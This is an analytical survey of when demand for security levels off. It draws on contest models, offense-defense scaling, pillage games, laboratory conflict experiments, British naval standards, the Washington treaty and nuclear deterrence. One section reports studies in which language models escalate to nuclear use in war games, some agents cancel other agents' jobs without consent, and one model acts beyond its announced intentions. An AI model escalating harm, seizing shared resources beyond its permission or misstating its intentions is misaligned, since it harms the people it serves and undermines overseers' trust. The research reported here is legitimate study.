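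Skaperdas warns that the inverse link between productivity and power does not always hold, and many productive states have also been powerful. But the logic applies closely to the locust-like agents described above, because they give up little that they value when they turn a star into weapons.

Skaperdas lists several reasons why the two sides may settle instead of fighting. War destroys things, leaders tend to dislike large risks, and a victor may get a poor mix of goods, such as plenty of land with nobody to work it. If 100 units of butter are at stake, the odds are even and a war would destroy 20 units, each side expects 40 units from fighting. Any division that gives each side more than 40 is therefore better for both. The threat of war then helps enforce the deal. But both sides have already spent resources on guns by the time they negotiate. War can also still break out if they disagree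 about their chances of winning.

### Choices that rivals make again and again

Powell (1993), in *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, models two states over an infinite number of periods. In each period, they divide their resources between military power and the things they value for their own sake, and either may attack. Powell proves that under certain conditions there is an equilibrium in which neither state ever attacks. Among the peaceful equilibria, one pair of outcomes is better for both states than any other, so they share an interest in keeping arms no higher than peace requires.

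An example much simpler than Powell's model shows what repetition adds. Two equal states each have an income of 1 per year and spend a fraction g of it on arms. Either can start a war that it has an even chance of winning. The war permanently destroys a fraction k of both incomes, and the winner takes what is left and never has to arm again. Each state has 1 − g per year left after arming in peace, and can expect an average of half of 2(1 − k), or 1 − k, per year from war. Peace is therefore the better choice only if g is no greater than k.

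In this example, expensive deterrence can give a side a reason to attack, because victory would end the expense. If war destroys 20% of income, peace can last as long as arms spending is no more than 20% of income. If attacking first raises the chance of victory to 60%, the limit falls to 4%. A rich civilization at peace for billions of years could face the same temptation, since ending even modest yearly defense spending would eventually save an enormous amount for whoever became a singleton.

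In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, Fearon (2018) considers two states that again choose repeatedly how much to arm and whether to attack, but that also have a set of disputed issues. Military strength influences how those disputes turn out even when nobody goes to war, so the states can want more arms than they need to prevent an invasion.

For example, suppose two owners each need 10 units of arms to deter an attack, and they dispute star systems worth 80 units, which they divide in proportion to their arms. Each gains by arming until it has 20 units, a quarter of the value in dispute. They then split the systems equally, as they would have with 10 units each, so agreeing to cut back to 10 would save each of them 10 units. They could not safely cut back to zero, because attacking would then be worthwhile. Demand for arms is limited here, but the limit rises with the value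 in dispute. Owners would have fewer reasons to arm if they agreed early about who gets which galaxies.

Fearon states in a published correction to the article that when one state values territory more highly, and the two choose their arms at the same time, the other state's arms also tend to increase. Fearon notes a parallel with David Lake's argument that democracies may be "powerful pacifists", with strong armies and little interest in conquest. Because a state may arm heavily in response to a rival's greed, a large arsenal is poor evidence of the state's own aims.

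In another paper on arms races, Fearon found that war may follow if either side departs from the expected buildup, and that the danger is greater the earlier in the race this happens. The result applies to two states with identical preferences and costs. If it also holds for expansion into space, the most dangerous time would be the early years, when nobody yet has an established defense.

The earlier finding that a moderate advantage for attack can be worse than a large one comes from Fearon's model. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* attributes this to the size of arsenals. With a moderate advantage, states need heavy armament to deter each other, and any war they fight is large. With a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and less destructive. This comparison uses the average welfare of states, but an owner that cares most about surviving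 would benefit little from a war being quick.

### When the balance changes with scale

The calculations above all treat θ as a fixed number, so if $1 million of defense offsets $3 million of attack, $2 million offsets $6 million, and the ratio stays the same even at the output of galaxies. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that this assumption can be badly wrong. They divide the defender's investment by the smallest attacking investment that would achieve a chosen level of success. This ratio is θ, except that it can change with how much the defender invests.

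One of their models describes an invasion. There are ten points along a front where the attacker might strike, and no more than one unit of force can fit at any point. The attacker needs twice the defender's local force to break through. The defender does not know where the blow will fall, so it spreads its force evenly, while the attacker concentrates. When both sides have the same total force, the formula gives these results:

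| Total force on each side | Attacking force that breaks through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 |

Adding force on both sides at first helps the attacker, who finds thinly held points and pushes more troops through them, but later helps the defender, who starts to cover the whole front. With five units, the defender has half a unit at every point and is safe from an attacker of any size, because the attacker cannot fit more than one unit at a point. In this case, R(x) levels off at five units.

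The Allied landings in Normandy in 1944 illustrate the middle of this range. The Allies used a long deception campaign to make Germany spread its forces over many possible landing sites, then concentrated their own on five beaches. They came close to the limit of how much force they could usefully concentrate, and Sword Beach became congested. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that if both sides' forces had been much larger, Germany could have defended all the plausible sites more comfortably.

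Their model of computer attacks follows the same pattern. A system has ten unknown flaws, each side finds one more at random with each unit of effort, and the attacker can use only those the defender has missed. If both sides make one unit of effort, the attacker can expect to find 0.9 usable flaws. At five units each it can expect 2.5, and at ten units each it has none, because the defender has found them all. The number of flaws therefore limits how much effort the defender needs, but only if the defender finds flaws faster than people add new ones.

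Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they give four conditions that are together enough to produce it: full coverage of a route stops any attack along it; the defender can fully cover every route if it spends enough; at lower levels of spending, the attacker can find gaps; and the attack as a whole succeeds if and only if it succeeds along at least one route.

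Missile defense probably doesn't meet the condition of full coverage. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of destroying its target, and a ship fires one at each incoming missile, 5 out of 10 missiles get through, or 500 out of 1,000. More interceptors would help, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could surround itself with a wall of interceptors, because they would interfere with and destroy one another. Drone swarms might do better, since drones can hover, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn.

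The missile formula implies that the number of interceptors a defender needs can rise faster than the attacker's arsenal. If a defender with the same 50% interceptors wants no more than one missile, on average, to get through, it needs 3 interceptors per missile against 8 missiles, or 24 in all. Against 1,024 missiles, it needs 10 per missile, or 10,240. The attacker's arsenal is then 128 times as large, and the defender's about 427 times. For an owner whose home would not survive a single hit, θ would keep rising as its enemies grew richer.

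So an estimate of θ from small conflicts could be too high or too low for large ones. For a small owner, the most important question is whether there is a limit to how much force an attacker can use against one target at once. In the invasion model, that limit protects the defender from a much richer enemy. Whether a similar limit exists in space depends on the physics of weapons and distances.

### More than two owners

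Adding owners can make each one less safe, because the others may combine against it. In the θ model, an owner attacked jointly by k others of its own size can be safe only if θ is at most 1/k. But the attackers must then divide what they have taken, and each must consider what its partners will do next.

In *Pillage and property* (2006), the economist J. S. Jordan models a world where any coalition can rob any less powerful coalition, at no cost and with no risk of failure. In one version, a coalition's power is its total wealth. Jordan proves that a balance of power can exist even when no single owner has everything, in the form of a "stable set" of ways to divide the wealth. Such a set always contains finitely many divisions.

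If three owners hold a half, a quarter and a quarter, the largest owner and one of the smaller ones could rob the third, since together they have three-quarters. But then only those two would be left, and whichever had more could take everything from the other. Both would be safe only if each had exactly half, and in that case the larger partner would have gained nothing by joining. So one of them always has a reason to refuse, and the third owner keeps its quarter.

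Equal shares are unstable in this case. If each of the three owners held a third, any two could rob the other and end up with half each, a safe gain for both. With more owners, small holdings can be stable if the pattern of halving continues. Among 31 owners who held a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, the smallest two would each have about a billionth of everything. They would be safe because each possible robber would fear what came after the robbery, even though they would be too weak to protect themselves from the rest.

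This protection is fragile, because if the largest owner grew from 50% to 51%, it could take everything at once. Only finitely many divisions are stable, so almost any change in wealth upsets the balance, and economies change constantly. *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009), a sequel that adds production, reports that the balance of power is typically too delicate to support every efficient division, meaning every division in which no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. A broader definition of stability can support them all for many kinds of power, but the model still assumes that robbery costs nothing. If attacks had a cost, small changes in wealth would be less likely to upset the balance.

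How much a defender must hold also depends on where power comes from. In *Stable sets in majority pillage games*, Jordan and Obadia model a world where the larger coalition always wins and wealth matters only when coalitions are equal in size, so two poor owners can rob a rich one. Billions of small owners would then have little to fear from a few people with millions of galaxies each. But if power comes from wealth, one owner with more than half of everything can defeat all the others combined.

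Political scientists have debated whether states should turn down a deal that makes them better off if it helps a rival more. Realists hold that worries about these relative gains make cooperation harder than optimists expect. The θ model gives one way to measure the worry. If a deal gives an owner 3 units and a possible destructive attacker 5, the owner needs 5θ more units of defense and has 3 more units to use for it. The deal therefore makes the owner safer if θ is below 0.6. If the rival is only predatory, its extra 5 units do not affect the owner's safety, and the owner only needs to protect what it has gained.

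Duncan Snidal argued that concern about relative gains generally fades as the number of states grows. When there are only two, a rival's gain is a loss of position, but when there are a hundred, a state that refuses a good deal with one of the others loses ground to the remaining 98. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, counters that such analyses rest on two implicit and inaccurate assumptions, one of them about how states measure a relative gain.

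The possibility of coalitions also complicates Snidal's argument, because an owner that fears all the others together must count every unit that any of them gains. But an owner that is already safe from 100 others of its own size must have a θ of 0.01 or less, so accepting the 3 units would make it safer even if its partner got 200. Relative gains matter most to an owner that is safe only because its rivals have not yet combined.

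### What stops the requirement from rising

The models differ most sharply in what happens when a rival becomes much richer and the defender does not:

| Model | Effect on the defender's requirement if a rival becomes ten times richer |
|---|---|
| θ model, destructive attacker | It rises tenfold. |
| θ model, predatory attacker | It stays the same, because the prize has not grown. |
| Skaperdas, with m equal to 1 and a very small defender | The defender needs about ten times as much to keep the same odds in a war, but may gain if the two sides settle. |
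| Garfinkel and Dafoe, invasion | It stays the same once the defender covers every point. |
| Garfinkel and Dafoe, missiles | It rises more than tenfold if the defender will accept only a fixed number of hits. |
| *Pillage and property*, with wealth as power | If the rival now has more than half of everything, the defender cannot be safe. |

In Powell's and Fearon's models, arming can also stop at a level that keeps the peace, because each side wants to spend its resources on something else and has something to lose in a war. This limit depends on the rival's preferences, so a successor with different values, or an AI system built to want only growth, could remove it even if the rival's arsenal stayed the same. The limit in the invasion model does not depend on preferences, because even an attacker willing to use up ten galaxies to destroy one planet would have to send its forces through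 the same few points.

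## Experiments with people and with AI agents

Experimenters can test the models' predictions by having people or AI systems play games in which players can take or destroy each other's resources. In these games, unlike in real wars, experimenters can remove one motive at a time and see whether the attacks stop.

### Striking first out of fear

In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) designed a game in which nobody could profit by attacking. Two people who never met each received 1,500 yen. For 60 seconds, either could press a button that cost 100 yen and took 1,000 yen from the other. Whoever pressed first also disabled the other's button. If neither pressed, both kept all their money.

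*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), a follow-up that used the same game, reports that almost half of the participants pressed the button. In another version, only one person had a working button and so had nothing to fear, and 1 person in 26 pressed it. Spite would have led people to press in both versions, so fear explains nearly all of the attacks.

Attacking out of fear could even be sensible. Let c be the cost of striking, L the victim's loss, and q the chance that the other person will strike. Someone who waits loses qL on average. Someone who strikes loses c if the other person waits. If both strike and are equally fast, each has an even chance of losing c or L. The expected loss from striking is therefore (1 − q)c + q(c + L)/2, which is smaller than qL when

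q > 2c/(L + c).

With these payoffs, the threshold is 18%. Since almost half of the participants struck, striking was the better choice for someone who cared only about money. Yet if everyone had expected everyone else to wait, nobody would have had a reason to strike.

The follow-up used lower stakes. Each of its 176 Japanese students received 1,000 yen (about $9), and a strike cost the attacker 100 yen and the victim 500. This raised the threshold to 33%, and only 19% of the students attacked, so waiting now had the higher expected payoff. The experimenters also grouped the students by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and students attacked members of their own group as often as members of the other. Men attacked more often than women (30% against 5%).

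The formula suggests that fear is most dangerous when an attacker loses little by striking compared with what the victim loses. If the attacker lost a hundredth as much as the victim, a 2% chance of being attacked would be enough to justify striking first. But players in the game cannot defend themselves or retaliate. Rivals that could both retaliate after an attack would gain much less by striking first.

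Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, studied a threat that lasted many rounds. A player could "deactivate" the other, who then lost all earnings so far and most future ones, and could no longer strike. Abbink and de Haan found no pure nastiness among players, but a strong fear of it led up to 80% of them to strike. Mutual trust reduced the hostility considerably.

### Arms races in the laboratory

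Abbink, Dong and Huang added weapons to this game in *Arms Races and Conflict* (2019). They paired 228 Australian students for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for AU$1. Either player could also pay AU$1.50 to strike. If the striker had more rockets, the victim lost all past lottery earnings and 90% of future ones. If the two had equal numbers, both suffered these losses, and if the striker had fewer, only the striker did.

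Striking never earned anyone money. Two players who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would never have armed or attacked. The students did both:

| Version of the game | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spending on rockets, all players | Average spending in pairs with no strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal start, rockets visible | 13 of 29 (45%) | AU$7.22 | AU$10.38 |
| Equal start, rockets hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) | AU$7.60 | AU$7.96 |
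| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) | AU$2.43 | AU$3.17 |
| Half a rocket ahead, with trade | 7 of 26 (27%) | AU$3.27 | AU$3.63 |

Spending did not level off in the first version. In 12 of the 29 pairs, both players bought a rocket every round until the game ended. But the rules gave them no cheaper way to be safe, since each rocket could offset only one of the rival's. That is a defense cost ratio of 1, at which an arms race has no natural end. The experiment can't show how people would behave if ten cents of defense offset a dollar of attack.

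Some players may have attacked to save money, and not only out of fear. One player got ahead in 17 of these pairs, and 13 of the 17 leaders attacked, nine of them immediately. A leader in the second round who expected the race to continue might have had to spend up to AU$11 more on rockets, while an attack cost AU$1.50. The repeated model above includes the same motive, because victory ends spending on deterrence.

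Hiding the rockets made attacks rare. In 16 pairs, one player had more rockets without knowing it, and none of these players attacked. But players still spent about as much on security as before.

The third version is the most relevant to small owners. In seven of the nine pairs that stayed peaceful, the players' rocket counts stayed at least one and a half apart, and in three of those seven the weaker player never bought any rockets. So a weak player could sometimes stay safe by posing no threat. But nine of the 30 players with a head start struck in the first round, before their rivals had done anything.

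When players could trade, the share of pairs with a strike fell from 70% to 27%. Each round, they could split AU$7 if they agreed on how, and a strike ended all future trade. Almost 90% of the bargains were equal splits, and with each extra rocket, players demanded only about three cents more. In Fearon's model, by contrast, states arm partly to get more from their disputes. These students had an obvious fair division, which owners arguing over galaxies might not have.

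A weak rival can also cause fear if it is growing. In the experiment in *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022), a rising power made an offer in each of two stages, and a declining power either accepted it or fought. The rising power's chance of winning a war increased between the stages. There were fewer wars when this increase was smaller, when the rising power could commit to its promises, when the two sides could communicate, and when they dealt with each other repeatedly.

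### Richer and poorer rivals

*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested games in which people could gain wealth by attacking, unlike in the strike games. In 24 experiments with 279 people, each member of a pair divided an endowment between producing and fighting. Production determined the pair's total income, and fighting determined how it was split. When the experimenters changed the rules to favor fighting, people produced less.

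Under some of the rules, the income gap between the two players became smaller than the gap they started with. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (2008), in *The Paradox of Power*, attribute this to poorer players fighting harder, which helps them only while m is low enough, as in the contest models above. But the losing player still got a share of the income and could not be eliminated, and the gaps between players were far smaller than a millionfold difference in stars.

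*An Experimental Test of a Predator-Prey Model of Conflict* (Anderton, 1997) varied the balance between attack and defense directly. Theory predicted that as offense became more effective, predation would go from none to full, and then to partial. Most players moved toward the predicted choices within a few of the eight rounds.

Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2019), in *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict*, tested whether people fight harder when they have larger budgets. Groups of three bid for a prize of 180 tokens over 25 rounds. Each player's chance of winning equaled their share of the total bid, and nobody got a bid back. In theory, each player should have bid 40 tokens regardless of budget.

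| Budget per round | Average bid | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| 90 tokens | 46 | 52% |
| 180 tokens | 70 | 39% |
| 540 tokens | 46 | 8% |

With 180 tokens each, the three players together spent more than the prize was worth. With 540 they spent less, apparently because the prize mattered less to them. To check this, Baik and colleagues gave other players a budget of 180 plus a payment they could not use for bidding. These players also bid less than those with 180 alone.

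So conflict spending can level off as people get richer, but in this contest the prize stayed the same and nobody could take a loser's unspent tokens. When people fight for safety, everything they own may be at stake, so getting richer also raises the value of winning.

### Living with and without an enforcer

In *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, Duffy and Kim (2003) put groups of ten American students in a simple economy for 30 rounds. In each round, every student chose to be a producer or a predator. Producers divided their time between making goods and guarding them. Duffy and Kim set the effectiveness of predators, a parameter much like θ, at 3.4, which put defense at a severe disadvantage. In theory, seven students would be predators and earn 60 cents each, and three would be producers who spent 70% of their time on defense and earned 41 cents each.

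Over the last ten rounds, producers in the three groups devoted an average of 56% of their time to defense, and slightly more than seven students on average chose to be predators. In one group, defense averaged only 29%, and in two rounds every student chose predation, so nobody produced anything. These students put too little into security, whereas the participants in the arms race bought rockets that they didn't need according to the theory.

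Another three groups had an eleventh student, who acted as a government by deciding how much time every producer had to spend on defense. Predation stops being worthwhile when producers spend more than θ/(1 + θ) of their time on defense, the same expression as for deterring a predatory attacker in the earlier model. For θ = 3.4 this is 77%, and because the students could choose only multiples of 10%, the government needed to set 80%. The three governments took about ten rounds on average to discover this. In the last ten rounds, fewer than one student in ten was a predator.

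When the government set guarding at 80% and everyone produced, each person earned $1.20 a round, compared with the $6 they would have earned with no predators or guards. People were safe, but guarding took four-fifths of their output because the government could order them to guard their goods but could not forbid theft. All three governments tried returning to 70%, hoping that the others would keep producing, with little success.

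Average total pay was 22% higher with a government ($34.95) than without one ($28.60). In theory, earnings per round should have more than doubled. The gain was smaller partly because producers without a government guarded less than predicted, which left them more time to produce.

The experimenters also set the rules so that the government could not gain by abusing its power, which is the main worry about enforcers. The government earned exactly what a producer earned and could not go back on its announcement.

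*Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict* (2012) reports an experiment in which people could use a commodity to earn money, plunder others or protect themselves. Letting them form groups and pool their resources, which they could use for plunder as well as protection, did not lead to more cooperation and may have worsened the conflict.

### Language models in simulated wars

In an early test, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had several large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of human writing, govern simulated countries during a 14-day crisis. The models chose among 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a war, and all were prone to arms races and sudden escalation, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports that arms races emerged among the eight countries even from neutral starting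 conditions.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game. In each period, two agents each chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. Each of four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played 20 games under each of four sets of rules, for 320 games in all.

| Rules | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of periods | 65% |
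| Three agents | 81% |
| Two agents that know there are ten periods | 100% |
| Two agents that can exchange public messages | 42.5% |

Under the first set of rules, almost every war began in the first period, and both agents attacked in about half of them, so roughly half of all the agents attacked immediately, much like the people in the game with the buttons. But the people had to pay to attack, while Chupilkin told the models that the best outcome was to attack an agent that did nothing. A model therefore had a reason to attack even a rival it trusted completely. Many of the models' written explanations mentioned the danger of being attacked first. To isolate fear, an experiment would need to make attacks costly and include a version in which the rival cannot attack, as Simunovic and colleagues did.

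A third agent also adds another possible attacker, so wars should become more common even if no agent becomes more afraid. If the agents chose independently, the extra attacker alone would raise the rate from 65% to about 79%, close to the 81% that Chupilkin found. Choices were probably not independent, so 79% is only a rough estimate.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash act as leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games over 329 turns in total. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

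At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side reduced its aggression only 25% of the time. All-out nuclear war happened three times, and in two of these cases a random "accident" in the simulation had raised GPT-5.2's choice to that level.

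The rules explain some of this aggression. The side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Payne gave the AI models no economy to protect (the "butter" in the earlier guns-and-butter models) and no reward for a peaceful draw, so they had little reason to stop.

GPT-5.2's restraint in one scenario was a poor guide to what it would do in another. It used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. When it played against a copy of itself in a scenario about defending an alliance, neither side went beyond nuclear signaling in 40 turns, even though one was slowly losing ground. The games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadlines may not fully explain the difference.

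### AI agents that share a budget

Most AI agents today work with other agents on ordinary tasks, where they can harm one another even outside war. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested five newer models in 77 such scenarios. In one group of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent with a list of jobs to run overnight. The agents shared a computing budget too small for all the jobs, and any agent could cancel another agent's jobs.

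| Arrangement | Share of the best possible result, Claude Opus 5 | Share of the best possible result, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent acts for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can send messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that cannot | 7% | 2% |

Few of these failures look like an arms race. As the teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents based on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen canceled or shrank other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs where this happened usually produced more value overall, so taking from others was sometimes a crude way to set priorities that nobody had agreed on.

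Adding a leader to the Claude teams improved their results at every team size. Teams of four and eight with a leader instructed to rank jobs by value did better than a single agent acting for everyone. Like the student government, this leader had no competing interests of its own, but it set priorities rather than protecting against theft.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found another way for peaceful agents to waste resources. Nine copies of a model had to spread themselves across the available capacity to complete up to eight jobs. For one model, giving each copy a different number raised the average from 6.00 completed jobs to 7.25, while giving them all the same number lowered it to 5.12. Copies with the same information tend to make the same choice. In a security dilemma, identical agents might therefore all hold back or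 all attack at once.

### Limits of the comparison

Talking helped in several of these experiments, but only if the agents used it well. In a simulated medical clinic, Paliskara and colleagues found that Opus 5 agents handled 81% of urgent cases successfully without direct messages and about 70% with them. The models in Payne's experiment announced their intentions every turn. Claude Sonnet 4 usually did what it had announced at low levels of conflict, but at the middle levels it went further than it had announced 70% of the time.

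The AI experiments can't show whether security spending levels off, because neither Payne nor Chupilkin gave the models a peacetime benefit that they would have to give up to build arms. A better test would let agents divide a growing income between weapons and something they value, with θ set well below 1 in some games and above 1 in others.

The models may also have been acting out the roles and history that the scenario suggested. Payne based the two countries loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, and described one leader as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures. Claude justified one escalation by citing its role as the aggressor and the scenario's warning that "this opportunity may not come again." Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently under the same descriptions, so the history cannot have dictated their choices. However, all three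 might still have escalated less in a scenario that did not resemble the Cold War. Payne also notes that Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

A related problem appeared in Chupilkin's games with a known end, where the models went to war in every game. They gave the argument from game theory textbooks that players who know which round is last should attack in it, and therefore in the round before, and so on back to the start. People often depart from such reasoning, as the Australian students did when they bought rockets that, by that reasoning, they would never need. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran every simulation in English, and asks whether cultural associations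 in other languages could strengthen a model's restraint.

It is unclear whether larger stakes would make people more or less willing to attack. Someone with a civilization to lose would have more to fear from waiting, but also more reason to build defenses and to check whether the threat was real before acting. The students in the button game could do neither, and nearly all who attacked did so within the first second.

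## What states have spent on security and when they stopped

Governments have faced much larger stakes than any laboratory game and, like the owners in the models, have no authority above them, so their budgets are the best available record of how much security parties in this position demand. In some periods governments openly tied their spending to what rivals had, but in others they stopped building long before they ran out of money.

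### Britain's navy and its rivals

In 1889, the British government asked Parliament to authorize £21.5 million for warships, according to Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates. It wanted a fleet at least as strong as the next two largest navies combined, a goal that became known as the two-power standard. The standard set no fixed number of ships, so if France or Russia built more, Britain had to build more to meet it.

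According to Hansard, Henry Labouchere, a Liberal member of Parliament, objected that this amounted to telling Europe "whatever you spend we will spend double". He exaggerated, since Britain needed only one more ship if France alone built one more. But he predicted that France and Russia might form an alliance and both build against Britain. He asked why, if the danger was a coalition, Britain should prepare for two navies and not three, or for every navy in the world. He quoted Sir Robert Peel, a former prime minister, who had warned that when every country arms in turn, "no increase of relative strength will accrue to any Power".

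Only one country at a time can meet such a standard, as with a θ above 1. Governments also had trouble agreeing on what to count. Labouchere compared 91 British ships, excluding obsolete ones, with the 93 that France and Russia would have by 1894, including obsolete ones. He concluded that the British fleet was already strong enough.

Lord George Hamilton had introduced the program as the minister in charge of the navy. Four years later, according to Hansard, he still called equality with the next two largest navies "the minimum standard of security". France and Russia had grown closer by then, though mainly because both feared Germany.

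Germany began to build a large fleet in 1898. Admiral Tirpitz, who planned it, did not expect it to match Britain's, but he wanted it large enough that the losses from defeating it would leave Britain vulnerable to other navies. British ministers saw the fleet as an invasion threat just across the North Sea. Britain made its own position harder in 1906 by launching HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so powerful that it made all earlier ones obsolete, including Britain's. *The Naval Situation* (1909), a letter printed in The Spectator, described near panic about a navy that everyone had recently agreed was strong enough. Parliament funded eight new battleships that year, although the government had first planned on four.

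Britain could not keep up the two-power standard against rivals like these. By 1912 the navy was aiming for 60% more dreadnoughts than Germany alone. Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, still insisted in 1913 that Britain could never let another navy come close enough to restrict its policy, as The Spectator reported. When war began in 1914, Britain had about 29 modern battleships and battlecruisers and Germany had about 17. Although neither side had become safe at sea, Germany had already begun moving money to its army because it was more worried about France and Russia.

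Britain's annual naval budget rose from about £12 million in 1888 to about £50 million in 1914. Yet historians usually put all British military spending just before the First World War at around 3% of national income. A state can want more security with every ship a rival builds and still spend only a small share of its income on defence, as long as the rival also wants to spend most of its money on other things.

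### A treaty that fixed ratios

After the First World War, the United States was the rival that Britain could not outbuild. President Wilson's 1919 proposal would have added more than 50 first-line ships and taken the American fleet past the British one, according to the U.S. Navy. Voters had little appetite for this, and in 1921 Wilson's successor, Warren Harding, had the secretary of state call a conference in Washington. The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922) stopped most construction of capital ships, the largest warships, and limited the total tonnage that each country could have as it replaced old ones:

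| Country | Limit on capital ships (tons) | Share of the US limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

If all five limits had been twice as high, the ratios would have been the same and nobody would have been safer. If only tonnage mattered, Japan could hold off the American fleet alone if θ were 0.6 or less, but θ would have to be 0.3 or less for it to hold off the American and British fleets together. Japan accepted 60% partly in return for a promise by Britain and the United States not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Without strong bases nearby, an attacking fleet would be weaker by the time it reached Japan, so the promise lowered θ as well as the ratio.

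The treaty did not limit the number of smaller warships, so the navies competed by building large cruisers. A fixed ratio also works only if every country stays content with its rank. Japan did not, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936 after it withdrew.

Britain had meanwhile accepted equality with a single other navy, largely because it did not expect to fight the United States. The number of ships it needed depended on which countries it feared, as well as on how many ships existed. Britain never returned to the two-power standard. UK Defence Journal's *Minister rules out two power standard for Royal Navy* reports that a defense minister recently declined a member of Parliament's request to restore it.

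### Military spending as a share of output

World military spending reached $2,887 billion in 2025, or 2.5% of world output, according to SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks military budgets. The share was 2.2% in 2016 and was last as high as 2.5% in 2009. It is still well below Cold War levels, which were roughly 6% in the early 1960s and 4% in the mid-1980s, according to World Bank figures. After the Soviet Union collapsed, even the inflation-adjusted total fell for several years, as Conversable Economist's *Snapshots of global defense spending* (2026) shows.

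A state can alarm its rivals even when its military spending stays a steady share of its output. China spent about 1.7% of its output on its military in 2025, the same as its average over the previous nine years. But because its economy had grown, this bought 62% more than in 2016. China's neighbors have to respond to the larger forces even though the share is modest.

The contest models described earlier predict far more spending than this. In Skaperdas's basic model, two equal rivals would spend 2.5% only if m, the decisiveness of conflict, were about 0.026. At that value, a side with ten times its rival's arms would win 51.5% of the time. The outcomes of real wars depend on arms much more than that, so something outside the model must be keeping spending down. Governments may expect bargains to hold, fear nuclear retaliation, rely on allies, or not want what their neighbors have.

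Military spending can also rise far above the average when a country is attacked. Ukraine spent 3.7% of its output on its military in 2016 and 40% in 2025. Russia, with an economy about twelve times as large, spent 7.5%. World spending of 2.5% therefore reflects that most countries do not expect a serious attack, and staying safe from a determined, richer attacker takes much more.

### When more nuclear weapons stop helping

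The reason demand might level off is clearer for nuclear weapons. A government with a second-strike capability needs only enough surviving weapons to make any attack a disaster for the attacker, even if it could not defeat that attacker. How many it needs depends on how much damage the attacker can bear, not on the size of the attacker's arsenal.

In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), former Pentagon analysts Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads reaching the Soviet Union would kill about 30% of the population and destroy 76% of industry. With 800 warheads, the figures would be 39% and 77%. Any government willing to accept the first outcome would probably accept the second too, so the extra 400 warheads would add very little deterrence.

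A simple formula shows what can keep the requirement from settling. Suppose a country must be able to land D warheads in retaliation. A fraction s of its arsenal would survive a first strike, and the attacker has I interceptors that each destroy one incoming warhead. The country then needs

N = (D + I)/s

warheads. With D set at 10, the requirement varies widely:

| Share of warheads that survive | Attacker's interceptors | Warheads needed to land 10 |
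|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 20 |
| 50% | 40 | 100 |
| 100% | 40 | 50 |
| 10% | 40 | 500 |
| 10% | 400 | 4,100 |

If the country can hide its weapons well, perhaps in submarines, more offensive weapons on the other side do not raise N. The requirement rises again when the attacker gets better at destroying weapons before launch or intercepting them afterward, which interceptors in orbit could do. A defensive system can therefore set off an arms race, because it threatens the rival's ability to retaliate.

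The superpowers built far more nuclear weapons than retaliation required. The world had more than 70,000 warheads at the peak in the mid-1980s, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026). One reason was counterforce targeting, aiming at the rival's weapons instead of its cities to limit the damage from a war. Under this approach, each missile that one side adds is another target for the other, so the number each side needs again depends on how many its rival has.

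Putting several warheads on each missile increases the advantage of striking first. Suppose an attacker uses two warheads to destroy each missile silo. If the missile inside carries one warhead, the attacker has used two warheads to destroy one, but if it carries ten, the same two warheads destroy ten. Kristensen and Korda (2026) note in *World nuclear forces* that leaders who fear such a strike may feel pressure to launch first in a crisis.

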